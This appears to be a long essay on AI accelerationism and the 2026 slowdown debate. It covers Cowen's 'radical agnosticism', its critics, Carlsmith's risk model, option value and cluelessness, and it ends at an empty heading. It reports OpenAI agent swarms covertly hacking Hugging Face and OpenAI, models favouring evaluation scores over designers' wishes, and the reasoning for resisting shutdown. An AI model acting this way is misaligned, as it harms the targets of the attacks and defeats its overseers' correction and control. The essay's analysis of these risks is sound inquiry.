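# Accelerationist attitudes toward AI and the emotional case for embracing an unpredictable future

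## What AI accelerationism is and where it came from

Accelerationism about artificial intelligence is the view that AI should progress as fast as possible, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it. Its supporters include pseudonymous posters on X, venture capitalists, some technology executives, and American officials who want to stay ahead of China. Many of them admit that nobody can predict what a world full of far more capable machines will be like, and some find that unpredictability appealing. The opposing view, AI risk concern, is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe grave enough to justify slowing or restricting it.

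### The dispute in late 2026

The two sides clashed publicly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX reacted favourably. Donald Trump rejected the idea. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his answer two days later that whoever wins with AI wins. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that he also said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen.

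*The AI safety debate is confusing*, a Texas Public Radio guide to the debate's factions from the same month, distinguishes two groups that want to speed up AI: effective accelerationists (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, and what it calls the tech right. Effective accelerationists expect AI to bring medical advances, higher living standards and relief from dangerous work, and they think restrictions delay these benefits. The tech right agrees, and also worries that regulation might let China overtake the United States. The guide's examples of the tech right are David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has also become a leading opponent of a slowdown.

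Sacks's own case is more moderate than the label suggests. He grants that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries. But in remarks collected by Freedom Bunker's admiring and partisan *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he complains that companies such as Anthropic inflate these worries far beyond the evidence. He suspects them of wanting rules that only large firms could afford to follow. He also thinks that a federal office that tested models before release would delay those models while China went ahead.

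On the other side, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, has shared a platform with Sanders. Bannon's part of the right worries about jobs, the power of technology companies and threats to traditional and religious values, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, are motivated by fear of human extinction.

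People who do share that fear disagree about how to respond. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop or to make sure that the most responsible of them stay in front. Amodei (2026) takes the second position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for enough of a slowdown to let safety work keep up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that a company racing to set a good example is still mostly racing, because even Anthropic's best practice is woefully inadequate.

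Positions have moved quickly. The September guide listed Brockman with the tech right as co-founder of a political fund for pro-AI candidates. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay they signed on 30 November, he and Altman ask for limits on superintelligence but still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The White House has refused a slowdown but has not left the companies entirely alone. Its officials met the signatories of a voluntary accord on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

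Some critics reject the way accelerationists and the people they call doomers frame the debate. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others in AI ethics want attention on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. A group that calls AI a "normal technology" doubts both the utopian and the catastrophic forecasts. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, goes further and treats the belief that building superintelligence quickly is a moral imperative as close to cult-like. She thinks many accelerationists and doomers mistakenly assume that AI is the most transformative technology of all time.

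### Why some people fear advanced AI

The fear starts from how engineers build modern AI models. They choose something they can measure, such as whether the model predicts the next word, passes a test or pleases a human rater, and then adjust billions of internal numbers until the score is high, rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line. The resulting system does whatever earned the score. That is usually close to what its makers had in mind, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

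In July 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI software, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as the prominent case of a wider tendency in advanced models to prioritize scoring well on evaluations over their designers' wishes. The attack is fair evidence that capable systems can pursue goals nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that such a system could beat humanity in a conflict, since OpenAI found out what its agents had done and disclosed it.

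A bad incident could become a permanent disaster if people cannot correct the system that caused it. Switching off or retraining a system makes almost any goal harder for it to reach, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent both, even without malice or a wish to survive for its own sake. People can notice and correct the problem while they can out-think the system, but if it can out-think them, their attempt may fail and they may not get another. Philosophers call the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, an existential risk. P(doom) is a half-joking name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

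Altman and Brockman also worry that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

Every step has its doubters. Amodei accepts the danger but denies that the chance of disaster is fixed. He thinks careful training, inspection and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Much of their disagreement is about how much skill and care can achieve against a problem that nobody has yet faced at full scale.

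### Four claims that often come together

Accelerationist writing tends to conflate four claims: that change is fast, that its results are unpredictable, that it is good on balance, and that people should welcome it emotionally as well as in policy. Each can be true without the others, and people in the current debate hold almost every combination of them.

Kokotajlo agrees with the most excited accelerationists about how fast AI will advance, but disagrees with them about everything else. He expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems improve their successors at an ever faster rate, and reports being "scared, sad, and angry" about it. The forecast is disputed. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI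 models. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure.

Ramez Naam is among those who doubt that an intelligence explosion is imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives Naam's reasons: AI still automates only short stretches of research, each gain in capability should speed up progress less than the one before, and faster progress would take exponentially more money and computing power. Someone who accepts these reasons may still think AI is good but expect it to advance more slowly.

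Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who used to carry "e/acc" in his X profile but later decided the movement was not for him, is optimistic about AI without treating its outcome as unpredictable. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira, who debated him, reports that Narayanan expects AI to be improving itself within a year and gives a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050. Yet Narayanan puts his P(doom) for the same date at "literally zero", because he thinks a market in which somebody must pay for every data centre will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. Shapira is not a neutral reporter, but Narayanan defended these figures in front of him. Someone who believes that nobody can know where AI leads cannot consistently share Narayanan's certainty, or confidently put the chance of doom at 90 per cent.

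People who think AI is good on balance can still disagree about how fast to develop it. Amodei trained as a biologist and joined the field hoping to speed up medical research. He still expects benefits "at least as incredible" as he first imagined, but he wants to go slower in order to get them. Rao (2026) sums up the same position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with a slogan: slow AI is smooth AI, and smooth AI is fast AI. If rushing causes accidents that lead to bans, people who want AI soon have a selfish reason to be careful.

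Someone can also love technological acceleration but want limits on AI, or want AI to move quickly without loving the unknown. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman asked for limits on superintelligence and wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." He has the accelerationist's temperament but, at least on this point, not the policy. Sacks is closer to the reverse. He fights almost every proposal for testing models before release, but his "biggest worry" is the prospect of a superintelligence that thinks of itself as a new species and is free to reject human instructions, which he compares to Frankenstein.

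### The word and the movement

The oldest strand of accelerationism, which has little to do with optimism, goes back to the 1972 book *Anti-Oedipus*. In it, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether radicals should withdraw from the world market or push further its tendency to break down social structures, and suggested that the answer might be to "accelerate the process". In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick, combined this idea with influences from cyberpunk novels and electronic dance music. They pictured capitalism driving itself towards machine intelligence and leaving humanity behind, an outcome that Land welcomed. The group had broken up by the early 2000s.

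The view got its name from a critic, Benjamin Noys, who used "accelerationism" in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for a line of thought he wanted to attack. Some of its supporters adopted the word. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams then proposed a left-wing version that would take over the technology capitalism had built and use it to free people from work. The far-right "militant accelerationism" that seeks to bring on social collapse through racial violence shares only the name.

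The cheerfulness of today's AI accelerationists seems to owe more to California than to Warwick. The extropians, a circle that formed around Max More's magazine *Extropy* from 1988, hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence, and they listed "dynamic optimism" among their principles. By this More meant a practised habit of looking for what a situation makes possible and then acting to make a good outcome more likely, rather than a passive faith that things will turn out well. The principle already contained the idea that people partly choose how they feel about the future, and that some of those feelings are better than others.

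Virginia Postrel turned a similar temperament into a theory of politics. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) she argued that the division between left and right hides a more important one, between stasis and dynamism. Supporters of stasis want a controlled future. Reactionaries among them want to keep or restore a settled way of life, while technocrats welcome change as long as someone directs it. Dynamists prefer an open-ended process in which many people try things, criticise each other's results and copy what works. They want a few general rules that leave room for experiments no one has thought of. This is mostly because knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can tell in advance which experiments will succeed. A healthy society should therefore expect an unpredictable future.

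Postrel's scheme fits the alliances of 2026 surprisingly well. She noticed that the conservative Pat Buchanan and the environmentalist Jeremy Rifkin were on the same side, and she could easily have placed Bannon beside Sanders. Amodei, who wants auditors and speed limits, is a technocrat in her sense. But her case for dynamism rests on trial and error, which works when people survive their errors and can learn from them. People who worry about AI risk claim that an error with superintelligence would not meet those conditions. A person can be a dynamist about restaurants, medicines and most software and still make an exception for superintelligence, and calling that person an enemy of the future doesn't show that the exception is mistaken.

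Four pseudonymous writers introduced effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", in a newsletter in May 2022. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had come to treat AI as a leading danger. The founders drew on thermodynamics to argue that civilisation ought to grow and use more energy, and they called their opponents "doomers" and "decels". Much of this was at least half joking, but investors took it up. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his profile and in October 2023 published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which makes much the same case from an investor's point of view.

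By the following summer the outlook had a political programme. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and declared American technological supremacy as important as any other political issue. That same month they explained why they were backing Trump. Masnick and Bode, of the technology policy blog Techdirt, are dismissive of the explanation. In a June 2026 post, Masnick argued that the investors had wanted access and power all along, and pointed to how offended they had sounded that President Biden would not meet them. The message had also changed by the time it reached the White House. Verdon's circle celebrated open-ended progress into the unknown, while the White House version is a race against a rival, with a finishing line. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Trump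 as thinking of AI chiefly as a contest with China.

The cautious side has roots in the same Californian circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known advocates of stopping, was a regular on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to bring superintelligence about sooner. Within a few years he changed his mind about the danger, but he still hoped for what superintelligence could bring. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made concern about the risk respectable, had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and many people who want AI slowed still hold it. They want the cures and the longer lives, and some also want to see other galaxies settled. Sanders and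 Bannon have no such hopes, which may be why they find it so much easier to ask for a ban on superintelligence.

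## The argument that nobody can predict where AI leads

Some accelerationists see the unpredictability of advanced AI as a reason to go ahead with it. The best-known version of their argument is *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay by the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with a colleague. He posted it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and people were still arguing with him about it in the autumn of 2026.

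### Cowen's essay

Cowen argues that recent decades have been unusual. Throughout the lives of nearly all living Americans, the United States has dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, and no truly radical technology has arrived. He calls this living in a bubble "outside of history". He thinks AI will end the technological calm, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the political calm. Hardly anyone is prepared for this, so he sees most reactions to AI, by both optimists and pessimists, as ways of coping.

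Cowen notes that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of what they would change, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era did either. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he links it to the Wars of Religion. He still thinks anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat".

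He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism". This is close to what economists call radical uncertainty, where nobody can give trustworthy probabilities to the outcomes. On this view, every specific scenario is unlikely. Extinction is a "distant possibility", but so is every other future that anyone can describe, so he gives little weight to the fact that it is possible. He also declines to argue with worried people about the details of AI, because he thinks long argument gives them the illusion that the future is predictable.

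He also thinks it makes them too pessimistic, because destruction is easier than creation and easier to describe. Someone who imagines the future from scratch will struggle to see how a good society would work but can quickly picture the end of the world, so they become more pessimistic the longer they continue.

Cowen expects readers to ask whhe would board an aeroplane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He replies that nobody can stay on the ground. The calm is ending anyway, so he asks whether people will get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI offers them cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. He adds that international cooperation is not a real option and that a self-confident civilisation would not turn away from more intelligence. He concludes that "we should take the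 plunge". He does not object to safety research, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen's argument depends heavily on the claim that "no change" is not an option. The claim is probably true, but less follows from it than he suggests, because people who cannot prevent a change may still be able to influence how and when it happens. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in a long reply to the essay, saying that if everyone must board some plane eventually, he would work on aeroplane safety. He agreed that AI would keep advancing and said he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. He was less sure that he had been living outside history, since he had seen rotary telephones give way to the internet and had lived through March 2020.

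Cowen also predicts more than his agnosticism seems to allow, since he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg points out that saying AI will be as unpredictable as fire or printing is also a bold prediction. He suggests looking at how old forecasts turned out. In 1950 *Popular Mechanics* described life in 2000, and Weinberg gives it some credit for video calls and easily cleaned fabrics, but the magazine assumed that a housewife would still be doing the cleaning. A reader objected that even the technical forecasts were poor, since the magazine expected her to hose down waterproof furniture and melt dirty plates in hot water. Weinberg conceded that he may have been too generous. The example still supports Cowen's narrow point that people forecast social life badly.

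### Popper and Deutsch on knowledge nobody has yet

Cowen mentions Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper as the thinkers who should discourage people from detailed prophecy. Popper gave a logical argument for this in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what will be discovered later. Anyone who could say today exactly what a future theory will contain would already have the theory. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

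The physicist David Deutsch built on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He separates prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, as with an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. A person in 1900 who tried to estimate the dangers of the twentieth century could not have included nuclear weapons or the internet, and would not have thought of them even as unlikely possibilities. Deutsch argues that prophecy leans towards pessimism because people can often foresee a problem but not the solution somebody will invent. This explains the bias better than Cowen's account does, because it identifies what pessimists leave out.

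Future inventions can also be dangerous, though. Unknown future knowledge includes both methods of keeping AI under control and new ways for AI to escape control, and Popper's argument gives no reason to expect more of one than the other. Deutsch bases his hope on a separate claim, that people with the right knowledge can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve. He does not say that they will always find that knowledge in time, and he criticises the blind optimism of people who act as if they knew nothing bad would happen.

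Popper also said that his argument did not rule out testing a social theory by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. The central worry about AI is a prediction of this kind. It holds that people are likely to lose control if engineers build a system that can out-think them and whose goals conflict with theirs. Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain why this prediction does not require knowing future inventions in advance. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but can be very confident of losing. The comparison works only because the two players want opposite things, and it does not show whether an advanced AI's goals would be opposed to human interests.

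### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Cowen within days in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy he attributes to Cowen is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander says people had earlier reasoned the same way about when AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they assumed it would not be soon, and it came sooner than most of them expected.

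This is unfair as a summary of the whole essay. Alexander quotes the passage on distant possibilities and the line about taking the plunge, but leaves out the part in between, where Cowen argues that the calm is over and lists what AI might give in return. But Cowen does use uncertainty to make extinction seem remote, and Alexander's objection to that is much harder to answer. He considers three possible justifications for that step.

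One argument is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the estimated chance that AI will do so should stay near zero without strong evidence. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it would do. The rarity of past extinctions is weak evidence about a kind of event that has never happened before.

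Cowen may instead mean that there are so many possible futures that each one, including extinction, should be given a low probability. Alexander replies with a list of things the aliens might want to do: share technology, study people, buy uranium, or spread their religion. Anyone could make the estimated chance of an attack as low as they liked by adding to the list. The method fails because the items need not be equally likely or equally detailed.

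The last candidate is a rule that any unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. No one had yet studied this, and the virus was spreading.

Each possible future may be unlikely, as Cowen says, but that does not show how large the total risk of disaster is. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, each with a probability of 1 per cent. If 30 of them end in disaster, the probability of disaster is 30 per cent. If only two do, it is 2 per cent.

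People easily confuse the probability of one scenario with the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at all, because they meet the danger through stories. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In it, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts the survivors with drones. Each of those details makes the story less probable, and Pinker, a psychologist who has doubted such scenarios since 2018, easily makes it sound absurd. But Alexander's estimate that AI will wipe out humanity, which Pinker gives as between one in five and one in three, covers every way this could happen, so doubting the drones is hardly a reason to lower it.

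The dispute is then about what share of the possible futures is bad. Mowshowitz thinks the share is large because, once something smarter and faster than people is shaping the world, the result depends on its aims, and only a narrow range of aims leaves room for what people value. He says this holds whatever the particular chain of events. Someone watching early humans master fire could not have predicted cities or steam engines, but could reasonably have guessed that humans would spread and push other animals aside. He sees the same idea in the myth of Prometheus, where the gods forbid fire to humans because it would let them take over.

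Mowshowitz's argument has a weakness much like the one Alexander found in Cowen's. Mowshowitz says a truly agnostic person should notice that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, would be worthless by human standards. This also relies on counting possibilities, but engineers train an AI towards behaviour that people approve of rather than picking one at random from all possible minds. Counting possibilities doesn't show how well that training works. If it works well, good outcomes may be common even though they are a tiny fraction of everything imaginable, but if it works only on the surface, Mowshowitz may be right.

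Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a related problem. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that anyone who gives another number needs to argue for it. But the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. A totally uncertain person would put the chance that AI kills everyone at 50 per cent if the only other option were that it doesn't, but at a third if the options were that it kills everyone, some people or no one. Total uncertainty therefore doesn't support any particular number, whether it is Alexander's 33 per cent or Cowen's unspecified small one.

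Unpredictability does, however, make a very low estimate of the risk of disaster hard to defend. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that better evidence will one day justify putting the risk at 5 per cent, their estimate today must be at least 0.5 per cent, which is 10 per cent of 5 per cent. People who say that nobody knows anything about the future of AI should presumably allow at least that much chance of being persuaded. They would need to know a great deal to be confident that the risk is only one in a million.

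### Cowen's later answers

Cowen responded in April with Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023) rather than a point-by-point reply to Alexander. In it he asked GPT-4 to name the leading refereed paper that uses a formal model to show that the risk from AI is fairly high, and he took its answer to mean that there was no such paper. He noted that Alexander and Mowshowitz, who normally cite heavily, had never pointed to one or complained that it was missing. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99 per cent, or even 30, surely somebody could model how the pieces fit together. He added that this did not make the claims of extreme risk wrong.

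Some partial models did exist. Cowen had looked at a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and decided that it did not count. Carlsmith breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability on the condition that the earlier ones have happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities: 65 per cent.
- People have strong incentives to build it: 80 per cent.
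- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways: 65 per cent.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40 per cent.
- The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplied together, the six probabilities come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Splitting the argument into steps makes disagreements easy to find, but the inputs are one person's judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each step were given 90 per cent, for example, the result would be 53 per cent. Cowen wanted something that other scientists could test, which is a fair request to make of people who ask governments to act.

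Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, partly agreed. In a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted, he accepted that people working on alignment had not tried hard enough to make their case in formal papers, and he knew of only one that had passed peer review. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show that the idea that AI systems will seek power against human wishes is a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought anyone who accepted this should want it investigated urgently, whether they put the chance at 10 per cent or 90.

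Cowen's demand also fits badly with his original essay. If every long-range forecast about AI gives an illusion of predictability, a refereed forecast does too. If a good model could change his mind, the future must be at least partly open to analysis, and arguing about the details is worthwhile. The new position is more defensible than the old one, but it is a claim about who bears the burden of proof. Cowen (2023) summarized it in May in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*: the worriers need a more convincing case, and they are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to avert a danger that is far from certain. Those harms are real, but they still have to be weighed against some estimate of the danger, and radical agnosticism was supposed to make such an estimate impossible.

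By 2026, Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use, according to Yglesias (2026) in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. Yglesias answers that the worriers he knows have given him mostly bullish advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia, which has paid off well. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and may then kill everyone. A sensible investor trades only on the first belief, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction.

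The challenge has some force, though. Economists have pointed out that people who expected either extinction or huge riches within a few years would have little reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract money, so long-term interest rates would rise well before the event. Shapira discussed Cowen's challenge from the worried side in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, and headed one part of the conversation "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". If rates stay ordinary, most investors do not expect AI to transform or end the world soon, which is some evidence against short timelines. That evidence counts just as much against accelerationists who expect abundance soon, and it is only as reliable as investors' ability to foresee something that Cowen said nobody can foresee.

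### What uncertainty implies about waiting

Whether uncertainty about AI is a reason to slow down depends on what people would learn during the delay. Those who worry about AI often assume that it is one, which is also too hasty.

Suppose that advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of success, with a benefit of 50 units, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, with a loss of 100. Waiting reduces the expected value by 5. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. If waiting would reveal which case holds, people could go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value would be 0.8 × 50 − 5 = 35. If waiting reveals nothing, they face the same gamble later, and the delay lowers its expected value to 15. Option value is the economists' term for the advantage of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why it matters most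 when a decision, such as flooding a valley, cannot be undone.

Real tests fall between these extremes. On the same figures, a delay that never raises a false alarm is better than going now if it would catch more than a quarter of the disasters. False alarms quickly reduce the value of waiting. If testing catches half the disasters and wrongly stops one good project in ten, waiting is worth 21, barely more than going now. If it wrongly stops one in five, waiting is worth 17, and going ahead is better. Accelerationists who complain about timid regulators are in effect claiming that the false alarm rate is high, and that claim deserves an answer based on evidence about actual testing.

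The size of the disaster matters too. If the loss were greater than 200, the gamble would have a negative value, and people who learned nothing by waiting would do better never to go ahead. Cowen would say that never going ahead is not an option. Many people who fear extinction would put the loss far above 200, so for them even a delay that teaches nothing is better than going ahead. For people who already think the gamble is favourable, unpredictability is a reason to delay only if they would learn something by waiting.

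A complete halt to AI development might teach people little, because researchers discover how systems misbehave by building and testing them. People learned more about how swarms of agents behave from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face than from years of speculation. This is a good argument against a halt, but it supports moving fast only if small failures keep arriving before large ones and resemble them closely enough to serve as warnings, and if developers have time to act on each lesson before training the next model. Slower development with more testing could therefore teach people more than either a halt or a race.

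### Which past cases resemble AI

When people have no direct evidence about something new, they usually compare it with similar things, and forecasters call the comparison group a reference class. Accelerationists use technology as the reference class for AI. Most new technologies frightened someone, but over the last few centuries technology as a whole has cut child deaths, lengthened lives and made people far richer. Mowshowitz accepts this record almost completely. He praises nearly every major invention from the wheel to the telephone, and he thinks even the technologies that societies suppressed were mostly good.

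The record is worse for those who did not have the technology. Guns and ocean-going ships were useful to Europeans but disastrous for many of the peoples they reached. Modern farming has fed billions of people but keeps vast numbers of animals in miserable conditions. Alexander gives the most extreme example. By his count, a more intelligent human-like species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor has always disappeared.

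The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. Alexander imagines an opponent who counts a hundred major inventions, none of which killed humanity. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate from a short record, adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of chances it had, then divides the first by the second. A hundred harmless inventions then give a risk of 1 in 102 for the next one, or about 1 per cent. Twelve extinctions in twelve successions give 13 in 14, or about 93 per cent. Alexander borrows the name "reference class tennis" for the exchange that follows, and he thinks the best response is to refuse to play.

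Both records are weaker evidence than they look. An invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it, so a perfect safety record is partly guaranteed. On the other side, anthropologists do not agree that each human species wiped out the one before. Some lived alongside each other for very long periods, and Neanderthals interbred with modern humans. Not every society that met a stronger one collapsed, either. Japan adopted Western technology in the nineteenth century and became a great power, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896. In the Americas, imported diseases killed more people than superior weapons did.

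Alexander is right that counting cases won't decide the matter, but comparing them can show what would. Printing made its users more powerful and had no aims of its own. It also spread slowly enough for people to adapt, and most Europeans could live through its first decades without noticing much difference. Conquerors pursued their own aims. Today's AI models are in most respects still like the press, though agents that break into another company's computers are a small step towards the conquerors. A superintelligence that did what people asked would belong with technology, while one that pursued its own goals would belong with the stronger species. Classing AI with either one therefore assumes an answer to whether people can control it. AI also differs from both in that the weaker party designs and trains the stronger one, and no past case shows how well that works.

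### Cluelessness

Philosophers have a more general version of Cowen's worry. Almost any action has effects that spread for centuries, and nobody can foresee most of them. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road slightly changes when several people get home. That may change which children they conceive, and so everything those children do. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this problem, now called cluelessness, is serious for anyone who judges actions by all their consequences.

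Hilary Greaves's "Cluelessness" (2016) distinguishes a harmless form of cluelessness from a troubling one. A driver deciding whether to stop has no more reason to expect that stopping will lead to a tyrant's birth than that driving on will. The unknown effects balance, so the driver can reasonably ignore them. The troubling form, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Charities that save children's lives, for instance, may also affect population size, politics and economic growth, with good or bad results much later. Greaves considers the idea that a reasonable person in this position has a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

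AI policy fits this description well. On the payoffs used above, going ahead has an expected value of 50 minus 150 times the probability of disaster. If someone can only place that probability between 1 and 50 per cent, the expected value ranges from 48.5 to −25, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to go ahead. The history of people worried about AI also suggests that good intentions can backfire. In April 2023, Marginal Revolution quoted a comment from LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, that ideas about alignment had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cowen concluded that the "Doomsters" were in practice the greatest accelerationists. He also predicted that their warnings would put national security officials in charge of AI, an outcome few Doomsters wanted.

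In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues that ignorance about remote effects should not stop anyone from pursuing a big and fairly clear good, and he thinks sustained economic growth is the most reliable one. Mowshowitz reads the AI essay as an application of that book. But the same principle also allows people to try to prevent a big and fairly clear harm. Cowen can hardly object to that in general, because his book values the stability of civilisation as well as its growth. He has to argue that the harm from AI is not clear enough, which requires discussing the evidence about AI that he had hoped to avoid.

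People who fear extinction can answer that its long-term effect is predictable. Most effects of an action eventually become impossible to trace, but extinction is permanent, so there would still be no people centuries later. Accelerationists have no long-term prediction this certain. But it doesn't show which policies make extinction less likely. A long pause might leave time for safety research, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead and delay help against pandemics.

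Cluelessness therefore weakens the arguments on both sides, but it weakens the case for sweeping plans more than the case for modest ones. "Accelerate everything" and "stop for thirty years" both depend on guesses about how whole societies will develop. A requirement to test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it also has distant effects that nobody can foresee, but its main purpose is to find faults within months, and people can check whether it does.

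## Feelings offered as reasons to welcome an unknown future

Cowen ends his case for going ahead with AI by challenging his readers' courage. Many accelerationists make similar appeals to courage, ambition, curiosity, acceptance and hope, and to the pleasure of belonging to a group that shares these feelings. Some of these appeals draw on serious philosophy.

### Three questions about a feeling

Suppose a patient fears a risky operation. Her fear is fitting, meaning it suits its object, because the operation might kill her. The fear may still be bad for her if it keeps her awake for a week beforehand. Whether she should have the operation depends on her illness and the surgeon's record, however frightened she is.

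Whether a feeling about the future is fitting, whether it is good for the person who has it, and whether it gives a reason for a policy are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against a mistake of this kind, which is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh at it. Likewise, the future may be grim even if gloom about AI is unhealthy and unattractive.

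Feelings can matter to policy in more limited ways. Fear or excitement may lead someone to notice a danger or an opportunity that a calmer person misses. A feeling may also affect events by changing how people act. And a government that cares about its citizens' welfare should care how they feel. But anyone who appeals to a feeling on these grounds still has to show that it is accurate, that it has the effect they claim, or that the happiness outweighs the policy's drawbacks.

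### Courage and self-confidence

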